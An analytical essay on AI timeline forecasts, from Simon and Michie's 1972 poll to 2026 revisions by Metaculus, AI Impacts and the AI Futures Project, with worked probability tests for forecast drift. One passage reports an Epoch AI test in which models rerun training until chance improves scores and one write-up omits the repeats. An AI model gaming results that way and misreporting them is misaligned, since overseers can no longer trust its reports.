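Herbert Simon, who had forecast a computer chess champion by 1967, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". People usually quote this without the next sentence, in which Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). He is partly right, because HLMI requires machines to do all work more cheaply than people, and Simon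 didn't predict that. But people might keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines could do all of them, so the omitted sentence doesn't weaken Simon's claim about what machines could do, which was wrong in 1980.

Donald Michie's 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI is a better guide to general opinion than these quotations from famous optimists. In Muehlhauser's reading, 27% expected systems with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. AI Impacts reports that almost everyone expected more than 20 years, perhaps because it treats answers of exactly 20 differently.

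The predictions of the 27% had failed by 1992, and by most definitions those of the next 32% had failed by 2022. So the largest group was right, but the median respondent was too early. Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident respondents were, so nobody can tell whether the optimists were certain or thought they were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier optimism had visibly failed. Investors and companies became excited about AI again in the early 1980s, but their interest was in "expert systems", programs built for one narrow commercial purpose. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The disappointment that followed is therefore poor evidence about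 forecasts of general capability, although people often count it as another failed promise of human-level AI.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to study such predictions in bulk. They started with 257 published statements about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the 50% year if someone gave one. If a prediction concerned only partial AI or superintelligence, he used its date unchanged.

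Reducing each predicted range to its midpoint makes the predictions comparable but discards the forecasters' uncertainty. "Between 2035 and 2045" and "between 2000 and 2080" both become 2040, even though the second range is eight times as wide.

Only 12 of 55 predictions put AI's arrival within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life, which doesn't support the popular joke that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Another joke, that AI is always about 20 years away, fit the data better, since 34 of 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead.

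Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which Sarma and colleagues still cited in 2026, rests on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that their public data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's intuition without further argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and Good each appear in both groups because they gave reasons for some predictions but not others. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post of the same title.

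Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field, and the groups no longer looked alike:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little. But people who worked on AGI clearly tended to give earlier dates than people outside the field. The predictions are still unresolved, so they can't show whether the people working on AGI knew more or were just more optimistic.

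Even the cluster at around 20 years is weaker evidence than the count of 95 predictions suggests. Muehlhauser found that the sources of about 70% of the forecasts in the collection he examined were the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of a close-knit group read each other's work, so twenty similar dates from them may reflect only a few independent opinions.

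### Earlier dates since 2020

Good's date moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970. In recent years most of the movement has been in the other direction.

| Forecast | Older median | Newer median | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, stronger AGI question | About 2070 (in 2020) | 2031 (end of 2024) | About 39 years earlier |
| AI Impacts survey, HLMI | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) | 13 years earlier |
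| AI Impacts survey, HLMI | 2047 (2023) | 2042 (December 2024) | 5 years earlier |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 (around January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | About 1.5 years earlier |
| Eli Lifland, automated coder | Early 2032 (around January 2026) | Mid-2030 (April 2026) | Under 2 years earlier |

The Metaculus figures come from 80,000 Hours, which reports that in 2020 the platform's forecasters put AGI about 50 years away. Metaculus's rules for settling the question stayed public throughout, so a new definition of AGI doesn't fully explain the change. But different people were forecasting in 2020 and 2024, and the median can shift when enthusiasts join, even if nobody changes their mind. The AI Impacts survey has the same weakness, since each round reaches a somewhat different set of researchers.

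Kokotajlo and Lifland are easier to follow because they are individuals who publish their reasons. Both work at the AI Futures Project and helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also says they chose a detailed story knowing that detail makes any story less likely to come true. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the December 2028 date their model produced.

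Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their predicted dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their milestone is an "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved earlier, by about a year and a half. A commenter on the LessWrong copy observed that the new dates lay between their original ones and those of late 2025.

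Two changes of assumption account for much of Kokotajlo's shift. He had thought that the length of software task AI could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, and he cut this to 4. He had also required an automated coder to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The longest such task in April 2026 took a person about 1.5 hours. With 2,000 hours to a working year, the number of doublings still needed is

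old requirement: log₂(6,000 / 1.5) = 12.0, or 66 months at 5.5 months each

new requirement: log₂(2,000 / 1.5) = 10.4, or 42 months at 4 months each

If the doubling time stays constant, the two changes together bring the date forward by two years. The published dates are earlier than either result because the project expects the doublings to speed up. The new doubling time came from measurements, but the new requirement, which accounts for six to nine of the 24 months, was a judgement about how good one model seemed.

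The AI Futures Project recognised this weakness in its next update, which it had meant to publish in the second quarter of 2026. Nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, so it added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift minus one grows exponentially, the wait is

months = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

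Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months. The result depends heavily on the present uplift. Anthropic employees' own average estimate of 4 would shorten the wait to 13 months, and Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 would lengthen it to 44 months.

This method, the task-length method and another based on AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs to each method. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing beliefs, and Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the uplift model before choosing his values.

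They also compared *AI 2027* with events. By their measures, AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, whereas the 65% they had used in April put it in 2028. The scenario was about right on automated coding and on how far China's best models lagged behind American ones. It wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and its largest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI. The authors chose the measures and graded their own work, but they also published the errors.

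### What a change of date can show

A forecaster's probability for a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2040, should not drift in a direction the forecaster can foresee. Someone who knows that they will say 60% next year already has the evidence for 60% and should say it now. Today's probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give later, weighted by how likely each is:

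P(today) = E[P(next year)]

Suppose a researcher gives AGI by 2040 a 40% chance. She thinks there is a one in four chance that a remarkable new system will appear within a year and raise her estimate to 70%. If none appears, she will lower it to 30%. Her forecasts are coherent, because

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

A forecaster may have already allowed for her estimate to jump by 30 points if a particular system appears. An onlooker who sees the jump may wrongly conclude that her earlier estimate was foolish. The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys could be such a jump, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between them. The shift alone doesn't show that either group of researchers reasoned badly.

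A long run of changes in the same direction is harder to justify. If her estimate were equally likely to rise or fall by four points each year, the chance of ten rises in a row would be 1 in 1,024. After the first few rises, she should have noticed that she kept underestimating progress and made a bigger correction.

Counting rises can mislead, though, because a coherent forecaster's estimate can be more likely to rise than to fall. It might have a 90% chance of rising by one point and a 10% chance of falling by nine. The average change would still be zero, but ten rises in a row would happen 35% of the time.

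A test based on the total distance avoids this problem. Suppose a coherent forecaster starts at 10%. Whenever her estimate reaches 80%, the event should go on to happen 80% of the time. If the estimate reached 80% more than one time in eight, the event would happen more than 10% of the time, which contradicts where she started. So the chance of ever climbing from 10% to 80% is at most

10% / 80% = 12.5%

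whether the climb takes one jump or fifty small steps. Going from 40% to 80% can happen as often as half the time, so it is hardly suspicious.

Coherent forecasts should also move back and forth only a limited amount. If a forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all the changes until the event is settled should add up to p × (1 − p) on average, or 0.25 when starting from 50%. Someone who swings between 40% and 60% every month adds 0.04 each time and passes 0.25 after seven months, which suggests overreaction to the news. The AI Futures Project's reversal is much milder. If moving a median by 18 months changes the chance for a given year by about ten percentage points, each revision adds only 0.01.

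By these tests, the recent record counts slightly against the forecasters. The survey's HLMI date has moved earlier all three times, but the first move was only one year, from 2061 to 2060, and three changes in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time by chance. The Metaculus forecast moved much further. Superforecasters and experts on the LEAP panel have also raised their expectations. But all these groups were reacting to the same few AI systems, so their shifts are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

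Some people think forecasters still react too slowly. METR's report from inside Anthropic prompted forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, to move their dates earlier again in November 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction but complained that people were "fixing their failure to update previously", because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. If he is right, the change was predictable and forecasters should have made it sooner. He also worried that some were now overreacting.

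When forecasters repeatedly revise a date in the same direction, it is risky to extrapolate and move the date further than they have. Someone who extrapolated the AI Futures Project's drift towards later dates at the end of 2025 would have been wrong within three months.

The test also requires the forecast event to stay the same. In its delayed update, the project said its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. Its earlier documents had implied the opposite, though some authors had already assumed this. Anyone comparing its dates across that change may mistake the change in definition for a change in the forecasters' views.

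### Why a median can move later without any news

The drift test applies to probabilities for a fixed event, not to median dates, which can move in a completely predictable way. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. Her median wait is about 13.5 years, so her median date is in 2040. If 2027 passes without AGI and she keeps the same 5% estimate, her median wait is still about 13.5 years, so her median date moves to 2041.

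She has a 95% chance of making that change, and she knows it in advance. Yet her probabilities pass the test. At the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51.2%. A year later it will be 100% if AGI has arrived and 1 − 0.95¹³, or 48.7%, if it hasn't. The average is

0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 48.7% = 51.2%

Forecasters can keep putting AI 20 years away, as in the old joke, without reasoning badly. If they see a 3.4% chance of AGI each year, their median date will stay 20 years ahead for as long as AGI fails to arrive. But the longer it fails to arrive, the less plausible that estimate becomes. At 3.4% a year, the chance of waiting from 1956 to 2026 without AGI was 0.966⁷⁰, or about 9%. Someone who had said "20 years" throughout should have begun to suspect that the yearly chance had been much lower, at least for most of the period.

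Forecasters can also become less certain as time passes. An AI Futures Project author, answering a reader on the project's blog, said that another year of data should narrow the range of predicted dates on average, but could widen it if progress is slower than expected. The later dates are spread over more years, partly because the project expects computing power and the number of researchers to be growing more slowly by then.

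These effects make the shift towards earlier dates since 2020 more striking, because each year without AGI should usually have pushed the medians slightly later.

### What success in mathematics implies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made one of the largest recent shifts. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

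Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2024 the leading models could barely solve any problems from a school mathematics competition, and two years later a model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Patel accepts that AI does best where results are easy to check, and he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved Navier–Stokes without being able to do either.

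Patel then argues that this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a proof that teaches them nothing disappoints them, whereas an AI company mostly wants a training method that works and can test one by experiment. Much of the progress in AI research also comes from combining known ideas with great persistence, which is what AI did in mathematics. He cites a researcher friend who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

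This is a serious answer to Armstrong and Sotala, who thought in 2012 that people could predict "grind", or progress through steady work, much better than insight. Their example of insight was famous mathematical problems. If thousands of AI agents can find by patient search what used to require a rare idea, some of the insight that AGI needs may also turn out to be grind.

But Patel has read too much into AI's success at mathematics before. In 2023 he asked the mathematics broadcaster Grant Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson said it would be one more benchmark. In *Grant Sanderson* (2026), Patel called that answer "very wise and correct". His new argument is better because it no longer treats a mathematical result as a sign of general ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*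 (2026), he says it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all office work, and he expects automated research to supply what the models lack.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do such research. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new way of improving a trained model. It judged their results against a recent human-devised method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The method was published too late for either model to have seen it, and neither had internet access.

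Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training considerably, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although both had noted that this would inflate the results, and Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats.

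Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still fell short of its result. So models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it. The misleading reports also matter, because a company that has to check every claim by hand loses much of the time AI saves.

This is a closer test of Patel's argument than any mathematics problem, but it covers only one method and a handful of models. Owen and Bye themselves say that progress has been exceptionally fast, and mathematics also looked out of reach until shortly before AI succeeded at it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code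 for the systems that run and serve OpenAI's models.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, keeps a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gives only a 10% to 20% chance that the next three years will bring a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research so much that progress accelerates sharply without more chips or new data from the world. Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil could therefore be right about the date even if AI becomes an excellent researcher, as Patel expects.

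How fast the loop runs depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose the first doubling of AI's efficiency takes a year. This is how long ten doublings would take:

| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Half as long | 2 years |
| 20% shorter | 4.5 years |
| The same | 10 years |
| 10% longer | 16 years |

Better AI researchers shorten the time to each advance, but the easiest discoveries come first, so later ones take longer. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. METR, however, found that Anthropic's progress had sped up and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Much of METR's data is private, so outsiders can't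 check this, and a single speed-up doesn't show whether the next will be larger or smaller.

Even a very fast loop might produce only AI that is better at mathematics and programming. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether intelligence consists of a few general tricks for learning or a great many things learned separately. If it is mostly separate things, developers will have to work through the economy's tasks a few at a time. He notes that programmers' total pay hasn't noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. Patel and Kokotajlo think that automated researchers would soon find ways for AI to learn flexibly from experience, as people do. Nobody has seen this happen yet, and success in mathematics is little evidence that it will.

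Kokotajlo's date of 2030 and Erdil's of 2040 make their disagreement look larger than it is, partly because the dates describe different events. Full automation sounds like a higher bar than matching experts, particularly if it includes physical work. Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Evidence four times as likely if this is going to happen as if it isn't would move Erdil from 20% to 50%. Erdil's forecast has already moved much earlier, since he used to argue that AGI was several decades away. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, so his later date doesn't depend on robots staying clumsy.

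Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated during 2027. If that means a 55% chance, and Erdil would say 10%, then full automation that year would be evidence for Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by 5.5 to 1. A year without it would favour Erdil's forecast by only 2 to 1, because Erdil would have given that outcome a 90% chance and Kokotajlo 45%.
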